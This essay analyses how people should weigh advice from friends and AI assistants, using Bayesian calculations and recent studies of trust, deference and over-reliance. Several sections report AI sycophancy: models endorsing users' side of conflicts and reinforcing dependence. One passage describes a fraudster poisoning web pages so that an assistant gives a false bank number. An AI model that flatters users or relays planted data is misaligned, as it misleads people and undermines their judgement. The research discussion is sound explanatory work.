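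### How far should advice move an estimate?

Psychologists have a standard way to measure how much people listen to advice. In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

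Suppose Owen guesses 60 people were near the fruit stall, Ruth says 80, and he settles on 65. His weight of advice is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored her, and a weight of 1 would mean he adopted her figure.

The best weight depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, so they haven't both taken the number from the same post. The typical size of Owen's errors, measured by their standard deviation, is 10 people, and Ruth's is 5. If Owen gives her estimate a weight of w, his final estimate is (1 − w) times his own plus w times hers. The variance of its error, which is the square of the standard deviation, is:

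(1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 5²

To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, set its derivative with respect to w to zero:

−2(1 − w) × 100 + 2w × 25 = 0

w = 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8

The best weight to give another person's estimate is the variance of one's own errors divided by the sum of both people's error variances. Owen should therefore move 80% of the way to Ruth's figure and say 76. This reduces his typical error to about 4.5, slightly better than the 5 he would get by copying her, because even a poor independent guess contains some information. The best weight would be 0.5 if Ruth's errors were as large as his, and 0.2 if they were twice as large.

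People respond to an advisor's quality, but less than this formula recommends. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 sets of data from about 17,000 people. They moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. We can't calculate the ideal weights from these descriptions. But anyone who always moves between a third and a half of the way will give too little weight to an advisor much better than themselves and too much to one much worse. If Owen gave Ruth the average weight of 0.37, his typical error would be about 6.6, and he would have done better to copy her.

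The formula works for quantities, but whether the warden shoved the seller is a yes-or-no question, so Owen needs the likelihood ratio instead. In both cases, a source that is more often right should change his belief more.

### Do people give AI advice less weight than human advice?

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), they found that people were more likely to follow identical advice when it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters were an exception, and this made them less accurate.

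Later work suggests that neither is a stable trait. *Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), reports that resistance to AI depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Another meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people generally preferred human advice when they had to act on it but had no clear preference when they only judged the content. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision mattered less to them personally. These results concern preferences and acceptance, so they don't give a weight for AI to compare with the 37% for a neutral advisor.

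People may also accept some of an AI's advice and reject the rest. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports four studies of investment decisions in which acceptance depended on what the AI advised. The human experts thought AI was good at using knowledge that can be written down, but they trusted it less with knowledge that is hard to put into words. If they were right about its strengths, this was calibration rather than aversion. Averaging trust across all kinds of advice would have hidden this pattern.

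### Learning whom to trust takes feedback

A listener can calibrate his trust only if he finds out when the source was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. In one experiment, students answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the AI was always right for some students and always wrong for others. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and the rest did not. Every student had initially answered the fifth question correctly and with high confidence, and the AI then argued for the wrong answer.

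Among students who had received feedback, the AI with the perfect record persuaded 67% to abandon their right answer, and the AI that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students therefore learned to trust the better AI more only when someone told them how it had done. Their trust misled them here because the researchers had arranged for the reliable AI to be wrong on the last question.

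An earlier experiment found that people without feedback can notice how accurate an AI is and still not act on it. Students who had talked to an AI that was always wrong estimated that it had made more errors than students whose AI was always right. Yet both groups followed their AI about 90% of the time on the last question. Across the experiments, trust tended to start high and fall when people saw errors.

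Jones and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. Everyone seeking advice received feedback, and they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The AI's success rate on the last question rose from 55% when it had been right on half of the first four questions to 90% when it had been right on all four. For human advisors, it rose only from 45% to 51%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. One likely explanation is that the human advisors often had to defend answers they didn't understand, so they got little credit for being right. They wrote much shorter messages than the AI and sometimes invented bad reasons for true claims.

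Outside the laboratory, people are usually closer to having no feedback. If an assistant tells Owen to put his savings into a pension, he may not find out for thirty years whether that was wise, and even then he won't know how the alternative would have turned out.

Designers have tried to help users in other ways, such as having the AI explain its answers. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. Seven found that these aids helped, five found that they did harm, and six found no clear effect. Raees and Papangelis also warn against using trust ratings as a substitute for measuring how people respond to advice, since people can trust a system highly without being able to tell its good advice from its bad.

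### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

If an AI declined to answer whenever it was likely to be wrong, its users would need less skill at spotting errors, but they might lose patience with it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Everyone chose first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their mind. Some people received advice on every decision. Others saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four, and were told in the instructions that the AI gave advice only when it was likely to be useful.

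The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions. The 30% who rated their own financial skills most highly switched 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes stayed silent, compared with 38% if it hadn't. Everyone else switched slightly less often if it had sometimes stayed silent (68% compared with 73%), though this difference may be due to chance. The self-rated experts also seem to have found the selective AI less tiring, probably because they had fewer recommendations to compare with their own opinions.

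The AI withheld advice at random, and all the advice it gave was sound. The experiment therefore shows how people react to an advisor that sometimes withholds advice, but not whether they benefit from one that withholds it at the right times. The experts' extra trust was reasonable given the instructions they received, but the AI's random silences did not justify it. A company could gain the same trust with an assistant that withheld advice at random, as long as users could not check.

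### Why people with an AI stop saying "I don't know"

People also have to judge when they themselves know enough to answer, and access to an AI seems to affect this judgment. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

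In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6%. A repeat of the experiment gave 44% and 3%. When the researchers displayed the AI's answer unprompted, as search engines now often do, people declined 1% of the time. Across the experiments without payment, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured it, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

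In some groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They consulted the AI a little less and did somewhat better, but they still rarely declined. With these payments, people should answer only if they are more than 50% sure. Those with AI were about 74% sure on average, so answering was sensible given their confidence, and their mistake was being so confident. People without AI also guessed too readily. In the experiment that measured confidence, those without AI who played for money got 33% right, 46% wrong and declined 21%, so they lost money on average.

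The participants' confidence was more reasonable than it looks. Nobody told them that the AI was bad at this kind of question, and someone whose chatbot is usually right might understandably expect it to be right again. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models often answered most of these questions correctly, but they did not test whether people also stop declining to answer when the AI is reliable. The participants' trust may have been about right for AI answers in general but far too high for obscure film details, so listeners have to calibrate their trust separately for each topic.

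### How well do people know their friends' reliability?

The human advisors in these experiments were strangers, so the results don't show how well people judge their friends. But the results suggest where Owen is likely to misjudge Ruth.

He gets quick feedback on some of what she tells him. If she is wrong about a train, he finds out on the platform, but if she says a mutual friend's marriage is in trouble, he may never learn whether she was right. His trust in her is therefore probably fairly well calibrated on trains and much less so on other people's marriages, and he may not notice the difference if he thinks of her only as reliable in general.

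Even old friends may have had few chances to test each other's reliability. Suppose Owen has been able to check four of Ruth's descriptions of events, and she was right each time. A witness who is right 90% of the time has a 0.9⁴, or 66%, chance of doing this. One who is right only 70% of the time has a 24% chance. If Owen initially thought Ruth was equally likely to be either kind of witness, he should now be about 73% confident that she is the more reliable kind, up from 50% but still short of the certainty people often feel about an old friend.

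Without feedback on whether advice was right, people may judge advisors by how much they agree with them. Jones and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung, in which people who received no feedback put more trust in advisors who confidently agreed with them. This works well if the listener is usually right. But friends often share opinions, so Owen may trust Ruth most on subjects where she shares his mistaken ideas. The politeness that Burt found in gossip would make this worse, because mutual friends would tell Owen stories that confirm his view of her.

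Owen's affection for Ruth can also bias how he counts her mistakes. When she gets something wrong, he may decide that she was tired, but he might treat the same mistake by the assistant as proof that it makes things up. He could reduce this bias by writing down a few of each source's claims, and how sure the source sounded, before he knows whether they are right, and checking them later.

After twenty years, Owen may know that Ruth says "definitely" when she means "probably", and that she goes quiet when she is unsure. He can correct for these habits even though she has never thought about calibration. He lacks this advantage with a new model, because an update to the assistant can change how often it is right when it sounds certain, and what he learned about the old version may no longer apply.

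## Over-reliance and justified deference

People over-rely on a source when they accept a wrong answer from it, or accept its judgement when their own was better. Relying heavily on a source is different and can be correct. Suppose Owen's assistant is right about closing times 99% of the time, and his own guesses are right 70% of the time. He should follow the assistant every time, unless he can tell which of its answers are bad.

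About once in a hundred trips he will then find a locked door. He relied on the assistant too much on that trip, but his policy was still a good one. If he overruled the assistant whenever they disagreed, he would go back to being right 70% of the time. So to show that people rely on a source too much, an experiment has to measure how often they accept right answers and how well they do alone, as well as how often they accept wrong answers.

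### Should an expert's view replace your own reasons?

Linda Zagzebski, who adapted Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, defends an especially strong form of deference. Her "preemption condition", quoted in Popowicz's *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, holds that an authority's belief that p is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". For Zagzebski, an authority is roughly someone who does what the layperson would do if they had enough time to learn the skills and study the evidence.

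Suppose a cardiologist is 78% confident that Owen's chest pain is harmless, while Owen is inclined to think it isn't. If he mixes his own reasons with her opinion, his confidence that it's harmless will end up below 78%. But she is more likely than he is to have the right level of confidence, so Zagzebski would say that any move away from her figure will tend to make him less accurate.

That last step doesn't always hold. When Owen and Ruth estimated the crowd at the fruit stall, Owen did best by moving 80% of the way to Ruth's figure, because his guess was worse than hers but its errors were independent of hers. Zagzebski's argument works when the layperson's reasons add nothing to the authority's. Popowicz gives the example of a non-physicist talking to Peter Higgs, who learns nothing about quarks from the other person's everyday observations of large objects.

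Preemption also has a practical justification. People tend to give good advisors too little weight, and someone who weighs advice badly may do better by copying the expert than by trying to combine the expert's view with their own. This makes preemption a sensible rule of thumb for some people, but it doesn't show that their own reasons no longer count.

Christoph Jäger objects that preemption separates people's beliefs from their reasons. Owen would have to remember why the pain worried him without letting that affect what he believed. Zagzebski accepts this consequence. She thinks people should prefer having more true beliefs to having beliefs that reflect all their reasons, if they must choose.

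### Can an AI be an authority?

The philosopher Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities. This depends partly on how the term is defined. An AI system may not qualify if an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons, but some systems probably do if an authority only has to be in a much better position to supply the truth.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects "AI preemptionism", the view that the output of a recognised artificial authority replaces the user's own reasons. He thinks the usual objections to preemption apply even more strongly to AI. A system with an excellent record may seem infallible, and its users may assume that it has already considered everything they know. A system that returns only a verdict also gives users no reasons to replace the ones they have abandoned.

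Verdicts given without reasons are a more serious worry with a program that labels X-rays than with a chatbot, which can explain its answers at length. But a chatbot's explanation can be persuasive even when it isn't the actual reason for the answer, so users who read it may feel better informed than they are.

Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which people add the AI's output to their other reasons. He says a user should withhold or reconsider deference if:

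- the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable;
- there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

A user with no reason on the list should defer, and so ends up believing whatever the AI's output supports, just as Zagzebski would advise. In practice, this is closer to preemption than Lange's description suggests. The two views differ mainly when the user has information the AI lacks.

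### When Owen knows something the assistant does not

Suppose Owen has had a dry cough for three weeks. He describes it to his assistant, which has a good record on common illnesses, and the assistant estimates a 5% chance that a medicine is causing it. Owen hasn't mentioned that just before the cough began, he started taking a type of blood-pressure tablet that can cause one.

If the tablets are the cause, Owen is certain to have been taking them. Suppose that only one in 40 people whose cough has some other cause started such tablets in the same month. The likelihood ratio is then 40:

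odds before = 5 to 95 = 1 to 19

odds after = 40 to 19, or about 68%

These numbers are made up, but the two views give very different results. If Owen lets the assistant's answer replace all his own reasons, he stays at 5% and keeps taking the tablets without asking anyone. If he adds what he knows to the answer, he reaches 68% and rings the surgery.

A preemptionist could reply that an authority's view replaces only the reasons the authority has considered. That amendment seems right, and it also shows how simply adding one's own evidence to an authority's answer can go wrong. Suppose Owen tells the assistant about the tablets and it revises its answer to 68%. If he then adjusts that answer for the tablets himself, he counts them twice and arrives at nearly 99%. He should let the assistant's answer replace the evidence it has already used, and add only the evidence it lacks. Lange's condition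 about novel evidence gives the right result whether or not Owen has mentioned the tablets.

The condition is easy to abuse, since almost anyone who dislikes an expert's answer can feel that the expert has missed something. A useful test is whether the missing thing is a fact that Owen could type in, such as the tablets. A feeling that his cough is "different" might be worth describing, but it gives him much less reason to overrule the answer.

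Some private information is hard to hand over. If Ruth typed in everything she remembers about the crate, the assistant would have her testimony but not her memory. The assistant is usually right about the news, but it isn't an authority for her on this question, and she would be foolish to disregard what she saw because it says that the seller pushed first.

Lange thinks few current systems meet his standards for an authority. Narrow tools for reading medical images come closest, because developers can test them thoroughly on one task. A general chatbot answers questions about coughs, pensions and market scuffles, so its user has to judge each time whether it is reliable on that kind of question.

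### What happens when the AI is wrong half the time?

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answers without much scrutiny. To see how often people do this, they ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. A puzzle of this kind might ask for the price of a mug if a kettle and the mug cost £22 together and the kettle costs £20 more than the mug. Many people answer £2, but the correct answer is £1.

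In the main experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one on each puzzle, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and was not clearly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

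The experiments on "cognitive surrender" mostly measured whether people ended up with the chatbot's wrong answer, not whether they stopped thinking, as the name suggests. Someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would also count as surrendering. Participants had no obvious reason to be suspicious either, since chatbots are rarely set up to give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational and can be the best policy when the system is statistically better.

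### How accurate does an AI have to be to help?

These results give a rough break-even point. Let q be the share of questions on which the AI is right, and suppose the gain and loss stay at 25 and 15 points. Access to the AI helps if:

25q − 15(1 − q) > 0

40q > 15

q > 0.375

So access would raise people's scores if the AI was right more than 37.5% of the time. The chatbot was right about half the time, and people who had it did solve about five percentage points more of the puzzles than people who didn't.

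The bar is this low partly because the puzzles are hard. Most people would have got the tempting ones wrong anyway, so a chatbot that recommended the same mistake often did no extra damage. The bar also depends on who is answering. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly chosen puzzle, which shows how well each group did alone. From these scores we can work out a break-even point for each group:

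| | Alone | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The 36% comes from the same calculation as before, without the rounding. People who were trying harder and knew how they were doing solved more puzzles alone, so they had less to gain from a right AI answer and more to lose from a wrong one. The AI had to be right more than half the time to help them. The figures for working alone in the third experiment are based on one puzzle per person, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

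Even an AI that is well above the break-even point can be dangerous to follow uncritically. The calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, but the mistakes an AI adds may be worse than the ones it removes. Suppose Owen wonders whether he can drink wine with a new medicine. Left alone he would play safe, and his usual mistake would be to refuse a harmless glass. If the assistant wrongly tells him that the wine is fine, he could end up in hospital. If an added mistake is k times as costly as a removed one, the break-even point becomes:

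q = 15k ÷ (25 + 15k)

When k is 10, the assistant has to be right about 86% of the time, and when k is 100, about 98%.

An assistant that passes the break-even test is better than no advice, but not necessarily better than a ten-minute call to a pharmacist, which Owen could also make. The more serious a mistake would be for him, the more often the call is worth making, even if the assistant is nearly always right.

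The calculation fails when somebody is trying to cause the error. Shaw and Nave placed the wrong answers at random, but a fraudster chooses where to put them. He needs the assistant to get only one thing wrong, such as the phone number for Owen's bank, and he can cause that error by planting a false number on enough web pages. Owen can't use the assistant's accuracy on other questions to judge that number, but that accuracy makes him more likely to dial it.

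### Relying too little

Some people in these experiments hardly used the chatbot, although it was available. In the third experiment's group with no pay or feedback, people who consulted it at most once solved 48% of the puzzles on which it would have been right, while more frequent users solved 77%. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, people who avoided it did better, solving 42% compared with 27% for the more frequent users.

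If both groups behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the frequent users would solve about 72% of the puzzles and the others about 47%, so people who avoided an AI that accurate would do much worse. The comparison is only suggestive, because people chose how often to consult the chatbot. In the second experiment, for instance, those who avoided it trusted AI less and enjoyed effortful thinking more.

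Under-reliance is harder to notice than over-reliance because people who ignore good advice rarely learn how it would have helped, while those who follow bad advice may find out when things go wrong. If Owen's cough eventually fades after he dismisses a correct warning about his tablets, he may decide he was right to ignore it.

People who say they distrust AI don't necessarily ignore it. In Landes, Francis and Everett's *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy than language models but found the two equally persuasive on everyday moral dilemmas. But according to Akbulut and colleagues, who describe the same research, people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

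### Following personal advice

Most personal problems, unlike puzzles, don't have right answers. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested what happens after people take such problems to a chatbot. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

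Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of those who had received suggestions about hobbies. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. The share who reported following advice was slightly higher when the chatbot knew more about the person (77.7%, compared with 73.6%).

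The advice did not make people lastingly happier than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt somewhat worse than the hobby group, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than people who didn't. This was just as true of the hobby group, so it may only show that people who are ready to change something tend to feel better.

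Luettgau and colleagues worry that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. That would be alarming if the high-stakes advice was worse, but they found no sign that it was. Their checks flagged fewer than one message in a thousand as potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those messages before anyone saw them. High stakes are a reason to check advice more carefully, but the study didn't measure whether people had checked. Someone who asked his doctor about the chatbot's suggestion before acting on it would still count as having followed it.

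The trial therefore shows high reliance but doesn't establish whether it was over-reliance. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, which might have been as minor as going for a walk. No group discussed the same problems with a friend, so we don't know whether 75.6% is unusually high. Advice also has purposes other than well-being. If the assistant persuades Owen to confront his landlord about the damp, that may be the right decision even if it makes him miserable for a month.

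### An advisor that takes your side

Personal advice is especially vulnerable to sycophancy because the advisor usually hears only one side. If Owen describes a quarrel with his brother, the assistant has only Owen's account to go on. When he defers to its verdict, he may be deferring to his own account, restated by a source that seems impartial.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared replies from 11 models with human judgements and found that the models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did, on average. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where readers had blamed the person who posted, the models affirmed that person's actions 51% of the time.

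The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot endorsed their actions felt more in the right afterward than those whose chatbot disapproved, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to make amends. Yet they trusted their chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

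The human comparison is the weakest part of this work. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in a footnote to the preprint that they took their human responses from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, neither of which is much like a friend. They also chose the Reddit cases because readers had judged against the person asking, so the human rate of taking that person's side was 0% by design. Any other advisor, including a second group of people, would probably have scored higher.

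In a letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made the related objection that people flatter one another too. Cheng's team replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that strangers with no stake in a conflict are a fair comparison for an advisor that many people regard as neutral, and that online crowdworkers' judgements gave similar results. But they accept that whether people close to the advice-seeker would differ more or less from the models "remains an open question".

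The objection doesn't apply to the experiments, because the researchers randomly assigned people to an endorsing or a disapproving advisor. But nobody went without advice or talked to a neutral chatbot, so some of the gap between the two groups may have come from the disapproving advisor making people more contrite. And when people discussed their own conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, so some of those who felt more in the right may have been right.

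### Can people see through flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group without AI, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and what the stock market would do. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding.

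The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet compared with no chat, talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. If they had taken its arguments at face value, they should have moved further apart. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers who had tried to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite.

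Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people discount flattery they expect. If Ruth always says that Owen's cooking is delicious, he learns something when she calls it "fine". The evidence partly fits this. Frequent AI users moved further from their initial leanings than others, and when the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than usual, it brought people together less. Maier and colleagues also found that participants noticed the AI's sycophancy, rating it as more sycophantic than the human advisors (d = 0.63).

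Both sets of results can be true. A flattering advisor may be worse than a candid one but better than none, because it still mentions facts and objections that the person overlooked. The topics also differed. Owen has little pride invested in a stock-market forecast, and may find it much harder to discount an assistant that tells him his brother started the argument.

People seem to like flattery up to a point. When Conlon and Schwardmann increased the flattery, users found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one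 were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Which remedies work?

Pay and feedback together had the clearest effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, they raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also accepted slightly more of the right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they had not simply become more suspicious. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Owen will seldom have either when he asks about his brother.

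Having more time also helps people correct a chatbot's mistakes. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those with 30 seconds per puzzle overruled it and found the right answer 6% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than those with no time limit.

Telling people that a machine wrote the advice does not seem to protect them from flattery. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave everyone AI-written replies but told some of them that a person had written them. People trusted the supposed human more, yet the sycophantic replies swayed both groups about equally. A colder, more machine-like tone made no clear difference either. The sycophantic replies had more influence on people who thought the advisor was objective, so a label that made AI sound neutral might increase that influence.

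Developers can instead change how the model answers. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team made a model more critical just by having it begin its answer with "wait a minute", though the report gives no figure for the improvement. Companies may be reluctant to make their models much more critical if most of their users prefer flattering answers.

Users can also take some precautions themselves. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people moved further from their initial leanings when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. This was only a correlation, but it suggests that Owen may benefit from asking for the best case against him. He could also describe the quarrel as his brother would, without saying which brother he is, and see whether the assistant's verdict changes. If he writes down his own view before asking, he can check afterwards whether the assistant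 gave him a reason to change it or only made him more certain.

### Relying too much on a friend

People can over-rely on friends in the same ways. Owen may accept Ruth's opinion about his pension because she was right about the trains, which Lange would call a mismatch of domain. She may also take his side against his brother out of loyalty. The experiment with false labels suggests that her flattery would sway him at least as much as a chatbot's, since replies labelled as human had the same effect and people trusted them more.

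None of these studies measured how often people follow a close friend's bad advice, so we can't say whether over-reliance on AI is more common than over-reliance on friends. But friends have limits that an assistant lacks. Ruth is asleep at three in the morning, and if Owen rang her about the same quarrel every night, she would eventually lose patience and tell him to call his brother. An assistant will discuss it as often as he likes. This repetition could make a mild bias in the assistant's advice matter more, though nobody has shown this for quarrels.

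A sycophantic assistant may also make Owen less likely to seek Ruth's opinion at all. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel that they had talked the problem through enough than people who had used a neutral one (d = 0.26). They also expected that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them (d = 0.18). Both effects are small. In a separate three-week study, a sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others, but its users became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to their close friends and family.

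Ruth may also have the advantage of private information. She has known Owen's brother for years and remembers that Owen said much the same about him last Christmas, shortly before he apologised. Owen probably wouldn't mention this when describing the quarrel, but Ruth can take it into account anyway.

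## When friends and AI advisors draw on the same source

Ruth's opinion of Owen's quarrel with his brother is useful partly because she knows things the assistant doesn't. If she had typed Owen's story into the same assistant and repeated its verdict, he would have heard one opinion twice. Two sources are independent to the degree that their errors have separate causes, and their agreement is evidence only to that degree.

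Suppose four of Owen's friends, none of whom was at the market, tell him that the fruit seller pushed the warden first, as his assistant said. If each friend had asked a different stallholder, Owen would have good reason to believe the story, but if they had all asked the same assistant, he would have hardly more reason than before they spoke to him.

### The guru and his followers

The philosopher Alvin Goldman made this point with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers' agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's word, even though each follower is right exactly as often as he is. Goldman thought the same about a rumour that Owen hears from four people who all accepted it uncritically.

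His argument uses the likelihood ratio. Suppose X believes a claim and Y agrees. The ratio for the two opinions together is the product of two smaller ratios:

(chance that X believes the claim if it is true ÷ chance if it is false) × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

A blind follower always agrees, so the second ratio is 1 ÷ 1 and changes nothing. Goldman adds that the same can be true of a follower who doesn't always agree. If Dele repeats 80% of his assistant's correct answers and 80% of its mistakes, the second ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is still 1.

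Say Owen starts out thinking it equally likely that the seller pushed first and that, as Ruth says, nobody pushed anybody. The assistant says the seller pushed first, and it is three times as likely to say this if it is true as if Ruth is right. Owen should now be 75% confident that the seller pushed first, and he should stay at 75% if four friends merely repeat the assistant's answer. If he mistakes them for independent sources as good as the assistant, he will multiply his odds by 3 five times, once for the assistant and once for each friend. That gives odds of 243 to 1, or more than 99% confidence.

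### What if the follower checks?

David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle isn't true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption, and that the principle's failure affects how people should treat rumours. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and argued that dependent opinions usually do add support.

*Belief Dependence* (Zach Barnett, 2019) explains Lackey's argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If he checked some of her working first, his agreement adds support, because an answer that someone has checked is more likely to be right than one that nobody has. If he only made sure that Beth was good at logic, his copying is still some evidence that she is. If he copied without thinking, Lackey agrees that his answer adds nothing, but she attributes this to his irrationality, not his dependence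 on Beth.

The same goes for Dele. Suppose he tells the assistant's story to a cousin who works near the market, and he passes it on only if she doesn't laugh. He might then repeat a true story 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. His agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 2, so it should raise Owen's confidence from 75% to about 86%. Dele's opinion depends heavily on the assistant's, but it is still some evidence.

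Barnett accepts that checking adds evidence, but he doesn't think irrationality explains every case in which the number of people who agree doesn't matter. In his main example, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people tell it from their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says one chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. Everyone is rational and nobody has copied anyone, yet an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely.

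Barnett concludes that an extra opinion counts only to the extent that you couldn't have predicted it from the opinions you already had. This seems to me the most useful version of the principle for AI, because friends who consult the same model are much more like the chicken-sexers than the guru's followers. Each friend may have asked a sensible question and had good reason to trust the answer.

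### How many sources are five friends worth?

Statisticians have a formula for partial dependence. Suppose five friends each guess how many people were near the fruit stall, and Owen averages their guesses. Call the number of friends n, the variance of each friend's error σ², and the correlation between any two friends' errors ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the average's error is:

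(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same multiplier for votes that are simply right or wrong. With independent friends the variance would be σ² divided by their number, so we can ask how many independent friends would do as well as these five:

effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If five friends' errors correlate at 0.6, the five are worth 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, independent friends. Asking more than five barely helps. A hundred such friends are worth about 1.66 independent ones, and the limit for any number of them is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67.

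A correlation of 0.6 is easy to reach. Suppose the friends' own guesses are independent, with a typical error of 10 people, and they all ask an assistant whose typical error is also 10. If each friend moves 55% of the way to its figure, their errors will correlate at 0.6. The table shows what this does to their accuracy, and what happens if the assistant is twice as good:

| | Typical error of one friend | Typical error of the five friends' average |
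|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks an assistant | 10 | 4.5 |
| All ask an assistant with a typical error of 10 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| All ask an assistant with a typical error of 5 | 5.3 | 3.4 |

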